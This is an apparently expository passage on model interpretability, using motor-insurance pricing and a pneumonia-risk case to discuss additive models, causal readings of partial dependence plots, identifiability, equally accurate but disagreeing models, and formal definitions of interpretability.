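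All these comparisons count a model as interpretable because of its type. Koike argues that this is too generous, because the surfaces that accurate additive models learn are often so irregular that nobody can interpret them or check them against what experts know. Koike's alternative allows each surface only one smooth hill or valley, which eight numbers describe completely: its height, the two coordinates of its center, its angle and four widths. With 15 of these shapes, the error for bicycle rentals was 66.0, compared with 99.8 for the explainable boosting machine with curves only and 49.4 with unrestricted surfaces.

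So even among additive models, there can be a trade-off between surfaces that predict well and surfaces that people can read. The same trade-off applies to the Actuarial Neural Additive Model. In the artificial test, its surfaces were rougher than the true ones. A smoothness penalty might have helped, but Laub and colleagues applied it only to curves because they worried that too many penalties would make the predictions worse.

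## Cause and effect in the model and in the world

The plots of an additive model show exactly how its predictions change with its inputs, but drivers' accidents may not change in the same way. The phrase "cause and effect" in the insurance definition makes the two easy to confuse. The phrase comes from Thampi's book, where one chapter, Manning's *Path to explainable AI*, describes interpretability as "understanding the cause and effect within an AI system."

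The word "within" limits the definition mostly to the system itself. Of the abilities Thampi lists, only finding the model's errors requires knowledge of the world, because someone has to compare the prediction with what happened or with what they know about drivers. But a person who sees an age curve slope downward can easily read it as a finding about how age affects drivers.

### An age curve that absorbs mileage

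Suppose, using invented figures, that claims depend only on how far people drive, at 0.01 claims per 1,000 kilometers. Drivers under 25 average 15,000 kilometers a year because their generation lives far from work, and older drivers average 10,000. The insurer records age but not mileage. With enough data, its model will predict 0.15 claims a year for young drivers and 0.10 for older ones, so the age curve is about 0.41 higher for young drivers on the log scale.

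If an analyst changes a driver's age from 20 to 45, the prediction falls by a third. This is cause and effect in the model, and anyone can confirm it by running the model twice. But a 20-year-old who keeps the same home and job for 25 years will still drive 15,000 kilometers a year at 45 and still make 0.15 claims. The prediction falls anyway because the model's age curve includes the effect of mileage.

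The result would be different if young people drove more because they were young. Growing older would then reduce their mileage and therefore their claims. Statisticians would say that age has a total effect on claims but no direct effect, since aging would not change the claims of a person whose mileage stayed the same. One year of the insurer's data could look the same in both cases.

An insurer that only wants to predict next year's claims can use the curve either way, as long as driving habits stay the same. If fuel prices rose and young people halved their mileage, their claims would halve too, but the model would keep predicting 0.15. If the insurer added mileage to the data and retrained the model, the age curve would go flat, even though the drivers had not changed.

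### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known real case is in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which describes a mid-1990s project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, scoring 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. The score is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

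The researchers also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of dying below that of the general population. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher than average. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the care that was keeping their risk low.

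The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed it by, say, retraining without the asthma input, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. So the researchers used logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

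Once the rule had drawn attention to asthma, an analyst could easily have tested a network for the pattern by running it twice on the same patient, with and without asthma. The readable rules helped earlier, when nobody suspected that asthma was a problem. This is an example of the benefit that Doshi-Velez and Kim expect from interpretability, though we can't tell from one case how often people notice such things.

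Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on data from 14,199 of these patients. It had 46 curves and 10 surfaces and scored 0.857, slightly higher than logistic regression (0.843) and than the better of two black-box models (0.849). The model again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but confirming this requires finding out how hospitals treated them, which the plots do not show.

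Repairing the model also takes outside knowledge. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it removes asthma from the prediction, which is still wrong for a patient the hospital might send home. The data cannot supply a better value if hospitals almost always gave patients with asthma intensive care.

In the slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says the original model is correct for actuarial use but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. A health insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually receive, whereas a hospital deciding whom to admit is about to change that care. Caruana also advises modelers to keep suspect inputs during training and edit their terms afterward. If a modeler removed asthma before training, related inputs such as wheezing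 could absorb part of its effect, much as age absorbed the effect of mileage, and the problem would be harder to see.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) applies them to interpretability. Association concerns how seeing one thing should change beliefs about another. Intervention concerns what would happen if someone changed something. Counterfactuals concern whether a particular past case would have turned out differently if something had been different. Questions at each level can be about the model or about the world.

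| Level | Question about the model | Question about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do young drivers get higher predictions? | Do young drivers make more claims? |
| Intervention | What would the average prediction be if the insurer entered 45 as everyone's age? | How many claims would young drivers make if they all drove 10,000 kilometers a year? |
| Counterfactual | Would this driver's prediction have been lower if the insurer had entered 45? | Would this driver have avoided last year's accident by driving less? |

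Knowing that a trait is associated with an outcome is not enough to predict the effect of an intervention. For example, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients, but sending them home would have led to more deaths.

Questions about the model are easy to answer at every level, because a trained pricing model is a fixed function that an analyst can run as often as necessary. Answering an intervention question about the world requires an experiment or strong assumptions. A counterfactual question about the world is harder still, because an analyst can observe only what actually happened to the driver last year.

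Moraffah and colleagues write that traditional interpretable models cannot show what a system would have decided in a different situation. This is too strong when only the inputs differ, as the 45-year-old in the invented pricing example showed. Their point holds for changes to training, because nobody can read from the existing curves what the model would have predicted if, for example, the insurer had recorded mileage.

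### When a partial dependence plot has a causal reading

A partial dependence plot is a common way of showing what one input does in a black box. An analyst sets that input to the same value for every policy in the data, leaves the other inputs alone, runs the model on all the altered policies and averages the predictions. Repeating this for other values produces a curve:

PD(x) = (1/n) × Σ f(x, cᵢ)

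Here x is the chosen value, cᵢ stands for the other inputs of policy i, and f is the model.

This differs from averaging the predictions of the drivers who actually have each value. In the invented table below, half the drivers live in the city and half in the country. In the city, 80% have a powerful engine, compared with 20% in the country. The first two columns of numbers are the model's predicted claims per year.

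| Engine | City | Country | Average for drivers with this engine | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.140 | 0.125 |
| Ordinary | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.088 | 0.100 |

The model's predictions are 0.052 higher on average for drivers with powerful engines, but about half of this gap arises because most of these drivers live in the city. Partial dependence uses the same mix of city and country drivers for both engine types, which reduces the gap to 0.025.

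Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that the calculation has the same form as a formula Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects without an experiment:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | X = x, C = c] × P(C = c)

The left side is the average outcome if someone sets X to x, not just observes that X equals x. The right side takes the average outcome at each combination of the other variables, C, and weights it by how common that combination is. If the model correctly predicts these average outcomes, partial dependence equals the right side.

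The two sides are equal when C meets Pearl's back-door criterion. No variable in C may be an effect of X, and the variables in C must block every back-door path, which is a chain of causal links between X and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into X. Roughly, C must account for every common cause of X and the outcome. In the example, living in the city might lead people to buy powerful cars and also expose them to more accidents, but the model includes region, which blocks that path. If people who enjoy driving fast also buy powerful cars, and no input records this taste, another path stays open. The 0.025 is then still correct for the model but larger than the engine's actual effect.

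The plot does not show whether the criterion holds, so Zhao and Hastie require knowledge of the domain's causal structure as well as an accurate model and a suitable plot. They warn that such plots should not replace a randomized experiment or a carefully designed study.

Breaking the rule against holding effects of X fixed can reverse a curve's direction. Zhao and Hastie studied house prices in 506 areas of Boston, where prices tend to be higher farther from the city's employment centers. But when they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and changed only the distance, the predicted price fell as the distance grew, mainly very close to the center. They suggest that being near the center probably brings other things, such as crime, that lower prices. Crime was among the model's inputs, so changing the distance alone left it fixed. The plot of actual prices therefore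 reflects the total effect of distance, while the model's curves reflect its direct effect. They add that their causal assumptions in these examples rest on their own judgment.

*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, the effects of changing one input while keeping the others at their original values. The paper also proposes a total dependence plot, which includes the effects of any resulting changes in the other inputs. An analyst changes one input, uses a causal model to work out how the others would respond, and then runs the black box on the new values. Someone has to supply the causal model, because an ordinary pricing dataset does not contain one.

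These conditions also apply to interpretable models. Zhao and Hastie note that in an additive model without surfaces, an input's partial dependence is its shape function, apart from a constant. An actuary who wants to read an age curve as a fact about drivers needs the same assumptions as someone who plots the effect of age in a neural network.

### Inputs that do not change alone

Claims about the model itself are safer, but they have limits too. In the 2024 slides *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*, Zhao separates explaining a machine from explaining the real world. Hidden common causes are not a problem when explaining the machine, because its predictions depend only on its inputs. But the analyst still has to decide what happens to the other inputs when one changes.

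Zhao illustrates this with two inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1 and independent of the other. The prediction is the second input, so the first appears to have no effect. Now suppose the second input is produced by multiplying the first by a hidden random sign. The data look the same, with the inputs still independent, and the model is unchanged, but changing the first input now reverses the second and therefore the prediction. No one can tell from the model and its data which description is right.

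If a model used only a driver's bonus-malus score, which reflects their claims record, entering a different age would not change its prediction. But ten more years of driving would give most beginners a better score, and their predictions would fall.

Changing one input alone can also produce drivers who could not exist. A partial dependence plot for age sets every driver's age to 18, including French drivers with the best bonus-malus score of 50, which no 18-year-old has had time to earn. The model still returns predictions for these drivers, although its training data contains none like them.

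Accumulated local effects plots reduce this problem. For drivers near each age, the analyst measures how a small change in age alters the prediction, averages these changes, and then adds up the averages from the youngest age to the oldest. The analyst therefore runs the model only on combinations close to those of real drivers. According to Zhao, a causal reading of these plots still requires assuming that no hidden common cause links the input under study to the others.

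Even a single curve can cross a range with no data. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the model's curve at 80 beats per minute is not evidence about patients with that heart rate.

### The same predictions with different main effects

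In an additive model with surfaces, the predictions alone do not determine the main effects. Take two inputs that are each 0 or 1: x₁ is 1 for a young driver, and x₂ is 1 for a powerful car. They are independent, and each value is equally common. Suppose the model adds x₁x₂ to the log of the claim rate, so that young drivers with powerful cars get an extra 1 and everyone else gets nothing. The same function can also be written as

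x₁x₂ = 1/4 + (x₁ − 1/2)/2 + (x₂ − 1/2)/2 + (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2)

The left side is an interaction with no main effects. The right side has a constant, a main effect for each input and an interaction.

| Driver | x₁x₂ | Constant | Age | Car | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, powerful car | 1 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Young, ordinary car | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Older, powerful car | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
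| Older, ordinary car | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Both versions give the same prices, but an actuary could interpret them differently. After plotting the version on the left, the actuary would see a flat age curve and might report that age has no effect of its own. After plotting the version on the right, the same actuary would report that being young adds 0.5.

We need a convention to choose between the versions. Laub and colleagues require every curve and surface to average zero and each curve to be uncorrelated with the surfaces that share its input. More than one version meets these conditions. The version on the left does if the constant of 1/4 is moved out of the interaction, because a flat curve at zero is uncorrelated with everything. The version on the right also does, as do two others with only one of the two main effects. A stricter convention would require the surface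 to average zero among young drivers, among older drivers, and among the drivers of each type of car, which is true only of the version on the right.

Their training objective can even favor the less helpful version. The smoothness penalty applies only to curves, so moving a bend from the age curve into a surface that includes age lowers the penalty without changing any prediction. The penalty meant to separate the curve from the surface can stay at zero. Training may never find such a solution, however.

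The stricter convention makes the main effects depend on the insurer's customers. If 80% of drivers had powerful cars, the main effect of being young would be 0.8 instead of 0.5. An insurer with the same policies and prices but a different mix of customers would have a different age curve.

Laub and colleagues remark that identifiability, which here means having only one possible set of curves and surfaces, "is not directly related to interpretability." This is defensible if interpretability means knowing how a prediction changes when an input changes. For someone with a powerful car, going from young to older lowers the log prediction by 1 in every version, which a reader can find by adding up all the terms involving age. But a reader who looks only at the plotted age curve needs the convention, so identifiability is a condition of interpretability for Laub and colleagues' own model.

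### Equally accurate models that disagree

Another problem is that several models can be about equally accurate but make different predictions. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose accuracy is close to the best. It is named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

Suppose that nearly all of an insurer's customers got their licenses at 18. One model predicts risk from age and another from years since getting a license. Their predictions are the same for almost everyone, so testing their accuracy on these customers would not separate them. But a 19-year-old's high premium would be explained by youth in the first model and by inexperience in the second, and the predictions would differ sharply for a 40-year-old who had just passed the driving test. Each model's curves would describe that model exactly, so transparency would not help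 anyone choose between them.

Zhao and Hastie found this type of disagreement in data on 398 car models. They used three machine learning methods to estimate the effect of acceleration on fuel economy. All three estimated effects were small, but they differed in direction. Zhao and Hastie do not compare the methods' accuracy, so the three may not have been equally good. On the Belgian motor policies, by contrast, six of the seven models had losses within 0.0015 of one another, so their accuracy gives an actuary little reason to trust one model's account of these drivers over another's.

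Retraining can show which features of a curve are stable. Caruana and colleagues trained their pneumonia model on 100 random resamples of the data and drew error bars to show how much each curve varied. Predicted risk jumped at age 67 and again at 86. The error bars were fairly narrow around 67, so that jump may be real, perhaps because retirement changed people's activity or health insurance. They were wider at 86, where the jump may be due to chance. But resampling with one training method cannot show what an equally accurate model of another type would learn. Caruana and colleagues also warn that adding or removing inputs can change the curves of the remaining inputs.

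The conventions that fix main effects don't resolve this, because they determine how a given function is written, not which function is used. An insurer can still correctly explain how its model reached a premium, but it needs more evidence before telling a customer that inexperience, rather than youth, makes them a risk.

### What a monotonicity requirement assumes

The monotonicity requirement for the bonus-malus score encodes a belief about association rather than causation. A record of past claims predicts future claims because the habits and circumstances behind them often persist, but it does not cause accidents in the way that bad brakes do. A worse score could even reduce claims, since a driver facing a higher premium has a reason to drive more carefully or to pay for small repairs without claiming. The requirement also reflects a view about fairness, because customers would object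 if making a claim lowered their premium.

Mileage would be a better example of causal knowledge. Driving farther on the same roads in the same way creates more opportunities for an accident. A requirement that predicted claims never fall as mileage rises would express this effect. It could also correct a misleading pattern in the data, for instance if people who drive very long distances mostly use safe highways and the insurer does not record road type.

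The asthma case shows how a causally correct requirement can still do harm. Suppose the modeler had required that asthma never lower the predicted risk. Without that requirement, the asthma term fitted to the data is negative, so the best permitted value would probably be zero. Asthma would then have no effect on the predicted risk, which is wrong for untreated patients. Readers would see no sign that intensive care had affected the data, so they would have less reason to suspect the terms for chest pain and chronic lung disease.

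Sometimes requiring monotonicity removes only noise. In the pneumonia model, risk appeared to drop above age 100, but there were very few patients older than 95, and the error bars were wide enough that the true risk could be constant. Caruana later cited this drop as a flaw that monotonicity can fix. The 2015 paper also mentions that people who live past 100 may belong to a rare group with genes that help them survive. A monotone curve would hide that pattern if it were real.

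A modeler can guard against this by checking the unconstrained curve first. Caruana describes making a finished curve monotone by averaging neighboring values that are out of order, so an expert can compare the curve before and after. If the change is small compared with the variation between retrained models, the requirement has probably removed noise. A large change in a range with plenty of data is worth investigating. Laub and colleagues forgo this check because they build monotonicity into the lattice. In their artificial test, they imposed it from the first stage of choosing inputs, so the test never produced an unconstrained curve for that input.

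Smoothness can hide patterns in the same way. Caruana advises readers to look for jumps at round numbers, because they almost always come from human decisions or social policy. A strong smoothness penalty would have turned the jump at 67 into a gentle slope, so nobody would have asked about retirement.

### Stating which effect a claim concerns

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should say exactly which causal quantity, or estimand, a claim concerns and then provide evidence that can determine it. They discuss research on the inside of large language models, where a claim might be that some part of a network "represents" honesty or "controls" the refusal of harmful requests.

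In the main example, a researcher finds that activity in one layer of a language model predicts whether the model will refuse a request. This is evidence of association, but it doesn't show that the model uses that activity. If the researcher alters the activity and refusals change, that is interventional evidence. It still doesn't show that this is the only mechanism, or that the result will hold for new kinds of requests. A counterfactual claim about a particular request also requires the researcher to specify what stays fixed.

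Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often wording goes beyond evidence. They assigned one of Pearl's levels to each method and one to the wording of its result. Readers could take roughly half the claims to be stronger than the evidence supported. The study is a pilot, and its results depend on how the annotators interpreted verbs such as "encodes," which some researchers may use loosely by convention. It therefore measures ambiguity in the wording and does not show that half the findings are false.

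The statement that age raises a driver's predicted claims is ambiguous in the same way. In the invented pricing example, the model predicted 0.165 claims a year for a young driver with a poor record. The statement could refer to at least four different quantities.

| Quantity | Size of the increase | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of the driver's age, compared with the average contribution of age | 22% | The age curve and the convention that fixes it |
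| This driver compared with a 45-year-old who has the same record | 16% | Two runs of the model |
| This driver compared with the same person at 45, with the record they would have by then | 65%, if the other contributions would all be zero | The model and an account of how records change with age |
| Effect of age on the driver's real claims | Unknown | An experiment, or data and assumptions that meet the back-door criterion |

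The first two figures differ because the comparison with a 45-year-old includes the interaction between age and record. The third is much larger because the record also improves in that comparison. All three are correct for the model, so an insurer that tells a customer only that "your age adds 22%" has not said which comparison it made. None supports the fourth claim, though customers may well interpret them that way.

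Unlike Laub and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues consider identifiability essential. They argue that without it, a label attached to one part of a network is unstable, because another equally good solution could spread the same information across different parts. Suppose one unit in the subnetwork for age becomes active below age 25, and an analyst calls it the inexperience unit. Switching it off might change the predictions for young drivers, which would show that the unit matters in this network. But retraining from a different random start could produce the same age curve with no such unit. A claim about the model is therefore better made about the curve than about the unit, provided that a convention fixes the curve and the analyst has checked that retraining reproduces it.

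## Formal conditions for a person to follow a model

An insurer can state exactly which effect a curve describes, yet people may still be unable to follow the model. Laub and colleagues require that people can easily understand cause and effect in a pricing model, but they give no test for this. Some researchers have tried to define one by describing the user mathematically and stating what the model must share with that user. Others leave the user out and study how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model.

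### Two routes to the same answer

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a model interpretable to a user if the user's own reasoning leads to the same answers as the model. Their name for this condition is inference equivariance. It involves three things:

- the model m, which turns an input x into a prediction m(x);
- the user's mental model h, which is whatever method the user has for making the same kind of prediction;
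- a translation τ, which restates the model's inputs and outputs in the user's terms.

For every possible input, the condition requires

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

Barbiero and colleagues use a square diagram to compare two ways a user can reach an answer. The model's inputs and outputs are along the top, and the user's versions of them are along the bottom. The top arrow is the model, the bottom arrow is the user's reasoning, and the two vertical arrows are translations. One route from the top left corner to the bottom right is to run the model and translate its output. The other is to translate the input and then work out the answer alone. The square "commutes" if both routes end at the same answer.

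In one example, a model takes pictures of zeros and ones as input. For a picture of a zero, both of the model's features are 0 and its output is 1. The user translates the features as "is a one" and "is red", and the output as "is even". The user can run the model first and translate its output of 1 as "even", or translate the features first as "not a one, not red" and conclude from them that the digit is even. Both routes give the same answer for this picture.

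The translation determines how exact the user has to be. An actuary who translates every prediction above 0.15 claims a year as "high risk" only has to know which drivers are above that threshold. The definition sets no minimum level of detail, so if the actuary translated every prediction as "some risk", the two routes would always agree even though the actuary would know nothing about the model.

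Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is interpretable in principle, since some mental model and some translation would make the square commute. In practice, interpretability depends on whether a particular user has both. They also treat it as a matter of degree, so a model is partly interpretable if the square's two routes agree for only some inputs.

Checking the condition one input at a time is impractical for all but the smallest models. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 100 pixels, each on or off, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) possible images. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. The observable universe is usually estimated to contain roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so Barbiero and colleagues are wrong to write that there are more of these images than atoms, though their claim would be true of images of 17 by 17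 pixels.

A sample can still show roughly how often the routes agree. If a user matched the model on 1,000 randomly drawn cases, the true rate of disagreement on such cases would probably be below 0.3%. This might be enough for an insurer that wants its staff to have a good general idea of its prices, but not for a regulator who wants to know that a worse claims record never lowers a prediction, because a sample can miss rare exceptions.

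### Three further conditions

In January 2026, Barbiero and colleagues kept inference equivariance and added three conditions meant to make it checkable and rule out misleading cases. They call all four "symmetries" because each requires something to stay the same under a change.

Information invariance requires the model to work from a summary that is much smaller than the input but keeps everything relevant to the prediction. In symbols, I(Y; X | Z) = 0, where X is the input, Z is the summary, Y is the prediction, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Once the user knows the summary, knowing the full input doesn't further reduce uncertainty about the prediction. If ten yes-or-no facts summarized the 100-pixel image, the user would have 1,024 cases to check. Post-hoc methods that score the importance of each pixel fail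 this condition because they leave the user with all 100 pixels.

Concept-closure invariance requires the model's variables to mean what people mean by them. Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a set of labels and the set of objects they describe, where each set determines the other. Translating "black" as "noir" is sound because both words describe the same objects, which is not true of "un". An additive model whose inputs are single pixels fails this condition even if its curves are simple.

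This condition is needed even when the answers match. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* describes a model with two variables labeled "nulla" and "unum", Latin for "none" and "one". The labels are reversed, so "unum" switches on for zeros. If the translation also swaps them, both routes give the same answer. A reader who trusted the labels would misread the model, and its predictions alone would not reveal the mistake. Finding it requires comparing the variables with examples whose meaning is already known.

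Structural invariance requires the model to belong to a class of functions that the user can reason about, such as straight lines or sums of curves. Barbiero and colleagues call this class the user's hypothesis space. Of the three additions, this one helps most in making checking feasible, because a user who knows that the nine-input additive model is a sum of curves and surfaces can learn its 3,690 values instead of checking a billion combinations.

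### The same model for a student and a researcher

Barbiero and colleagues illustrate structural invariance with exclusive-or, the rule that something is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. A staircase lamp with a switch at each end often works this way. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when a switch is up and 0 when it is down. The model gives the probability that the lamp is on as

P = σ(α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β),

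where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns a score s into a probability. They leave α and β open. The table uses α = 4 and β = −2.

| x₁ | x₂ | Model's score | Probability that the lamp is on | A linear attempt: 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 | 6 |

A student who reasons only in linear terms can consider any score of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. For every such formula, the scores in the first and last rows have the same sum as the scores in the two middle rows, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. The model's scores for these pairs add up to −4 and 4, so no linear formula can reproduce them, and the model is not interpretable to the student.

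A researcher's hypothesis space also includes functions with a bend, of the form a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃ max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + b. Setting a₁ and a₂ to 4, a₃ to −8 and b to −2 gives the model's score in all four rows, so the same model is interpretable to the researcher.

The strict verdict depends on the artificial assumption that the student thinks only in linear formulas. A real student could memorize the four rows in a few seconds and predict the lamp perfectly. Even a linear formula can match any three rows, so the model would be three-quarters interpretable if interpretability has degrees. The assumption is more realistic with nine inputs, because nobody can memorize a billion rows. An insurance customer who could read an additive model's curves but not its surfaces would be in the student's position, because exclusive-or is an interaction and no sum of separate curves can represent it.

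Barbiero and colleagues write that properties such as monotonicity and sparsity are structural properties chosen to suit a given user and "not first principles", so on this account they are not part of what "interpretable" means. A monotone curve helps someone who thinks in terms of "more of this means more of that". Sparsity can also help satisfy information invariance, since dropping irrelevant inputs leaves a smaller summary. The insurance list would then describe actuaries and their work, and a different list could be right for bedside doctors.

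However, the account still leaves open who writes the list. Barbiero and colleagues say that monotonicity is a critical requirement in medical risk scoring and that unconstrained deep networks are therefore not interpretable in that field. This is close to the template that Rudin and colleagues proposed, with the user's hypothesis space in place of the domain's constraints. Barbiero and colleagues use the same approach to answer Murphy's claim that no universal mathematical definition will ever exist. Their formulas are the same for everybody but include a variable for the user, which someone still has to specify.

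### The Standard Interpretable Model

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, which appeared in June 2026 and has changed since, reorganizes these ideas. Barbiero and colleagues now describe a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary, a way of judging how well each word applies to an object, and limited time to reason. They replace the four conditions with three premises:

- Concept alignment: the model's concepts must change in the same direction as the user's. If the user judges one apple to be larger than another, the model's value for size must be higher too, but the numbers themselves do not matter.
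- Concept-prediction dependency: if no concept changes, the prediction must not change. Turning an apple upside down leaves it as round and as small as before, so a model that relies on roundness and size must make the same prediction.
- Hypothesis space alignment: the model must combine concepts in a way that the user has time to reason about. A rule with a thousand conditions fails, even if each condition is clear.

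Predicting the model's output, previously a separate condition, is now one of several things the user might want to do, along with finding faults and controlling the model. Barbiero and colleagues say the premises can be replaced, much as Euclid's postulates can be replaced to give a different geometry.

Concept alignment requires a model to rank objects in the same order as the user, and ordinary accuracy can measure this poorly. In a small test, Barbiero and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a user's scores. It had the lowest average error of three models but put the most pairs of objects in the wrong order. They also gave pairs of pictures of a digit in different shades of red to three models that process both images and text. The models often misidentified the redder picture, and two of them sometimes changed their answer when the pictures swapped places.

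To check hypothesis space alignment, Barbiero and colleagues describe a class of functions by a transformation that leaves its members unchanged. For example, a function is linear if its value at any point equals the average of its values at equal distances on either side. The function c² fails this test because its value at 3 is 9, while the average of its values at 2 and 4 is 10. The smoothness penalty in the Actuarial Neural Additive Model measures this difference, scaled for distance. The penalty therefore pushes the model toward curves that a person who reasons with linear functions could follow.

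A modeler can impose the premises in two ways. The first is to add a penalty to the loss for each violation, which works with any model but doesn't guarantee that the premises hold. When Barbiero and colleagues penalized violations of concept-prediction dependency at a single point, the trained network satisfied the premise near that point but violated it elsewhere. The second is to build the model so that it cannot violate the premise, for instance by giving its final stage access only to the concepts. This guarantee is also why Laub and colleagues preferred a lattice to a monotonicity penalty.

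In a table comparing methods, Barbiero and colleagues mark neural additive models as failing all three premises, because nothing in the design ensures that the inputs are concepts the user shares. This criticism is fair when the inputs are pixels, but in motor insurance, inputs such as driver age and engine power already have plain meanings. If all the inputs are shared concepts, the prediction depends only on concepts, and the remaining question is whether the user can reason about a sum of curves and surfaces.

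### Does interpretability still cost accuracy?

The abstract of *The Standard Interpretable Model* calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". The main evidence comes from five small language models that Barbiero and colleagues trained from scratch on text based on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. All five predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of 2,000. One is an ordinary, opaque model. The other four first estimate 623 concepts that describe the text, then combine them linearly to make the prediction.

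Three of these four also have a residual, an extra part that can use information the concepts leave out. In the design that Barbiero and colleagues propose, the concept-based part trains on its own errors, and the residual learns to correct the remaining errors without influencing that part. They call this isolation. They also train for consistency, which means that changing a concept should shift the scores of the full model and the concept-based part by the same amount.

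Perplexity is the usual measure of a language model's accuracy. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Barbiero and colleagues also measured how much changing a concept altered the predictions.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 4.21 million | Lowest | Does not apply |
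| Concepts only | 4.92 million | More than 10 times the opaque model's | Largest |
| Concepts and unrestricted residual | 9.78 million | Within a small factor of the opaque model's | About a third of the concepts-only model's |
| Concepts and residual, Steerling design | 6.07 million | Within a small factor of the opaque model's | Smallest |
| Concepts and isolated residual | 6.02 million | Lowest of the four concept-based models | About two-thirds of the concepts-only model's |

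The proposed design predicted better than the other concept-based models, and people could still steer it. Setting a group of related concepts to 1 instead of 0 more than doubled the probability of the tokens associated with that group.

But these results do not show that the trade-off is an artefact. The concepts-only model meets the premises most fully and is by far the least accurate. The proposed model owes its accuracy to the residual, which can change a prediction when no concept has changed and so violates concept-prediction dependency. Switching the residual off restores the premise but raises perplexity to about the level of the concepts-only model, so neither setting both predicts well and meets every premise. Even with the residual on, the proposed model closed most but not all of the gap with the opaque model, and it used about 43% more parameters.

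The paper's theory leads to the same conclusion. A calculation based on the concepts cannot contain more information about the outcome than the input does, so information is lost whenever the vocabulary leaves out a relevant fact. Restricting how the model combines the concepts can lose more. A better vocabulary would reduce the loss, so the size of the trade-off depends on design. The trade-off may already be close to zero for tables of meaningful inputs, but it was large for next-token prediction with 623 concepts.

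Barbiero and colleagues found a similar tension in Steerling-8B, a much larger language model with about 33,000 human-defined concepts. Roughly 500 of these accounted for nearly all of the model's predictions at a given point. That is still too many for a person to inspect, but restricting the model to 16 concepts made its predictions worse.

An insurer could copy the design by adding a neural network's correction to the prediction of an additive model. Consistency would help less than it seems to, because it describes the effect of editing a concept inside the model while the input stays the same. When a real driver makes a claim, the input changes too, which may change the correction in a way that nobody can see from the additive part.

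### Ranking models by the difficulty of questions about them

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares classes of models by how much computation it takes to answer questions about individual decisions, and it does not describe the user.

Suppose an insurer accepts an applicant if the following score is at least zero, where each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

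3 × (no recent claims) + 2 × (garage) + 1 × (ordinary engine) − 4

Three of the questions that Barceló and colleagues study look like this:

- Minimum change required: what is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse the decision? An applicant with an ordinary engine, recent claims and no garage scores −3. Changing the claims record alone raises the score to 0, so the answer is one.
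- Minimum sufficient reason: what is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision? For an applicant with all three advantages, having no recent claims and a garage is enough, whatever the engine. No single fact is.
- Counting completions: if only some facts are known, how many of the possible applicants would the insurer accept? Of the four kinds of applicant with no recent claims, it accepts three.

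Anyone can answer these questions by hand for a model with three inputs, but as models grow, some types become much harder to answer them for than others. For a linear model, a program can find the fewest inputs that must change to flip the decision. It sorts the inputs by how much changing each would help, then changes them in that order until the decision flips. No similarly fast method is known for neural networks in general.

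The table shows how hard each question is to answer, and adds a fourth question, whether a given set of facts guarantees the decision. Decision diagrams generalize decision trees. "Fast" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are classes of problems with no known fast method. Computer scientists believe that problems complete for Σ₂ᵖ are harder than those complete for NP or its counterpart coNP, and that #P, which concerns counting, is harder still.

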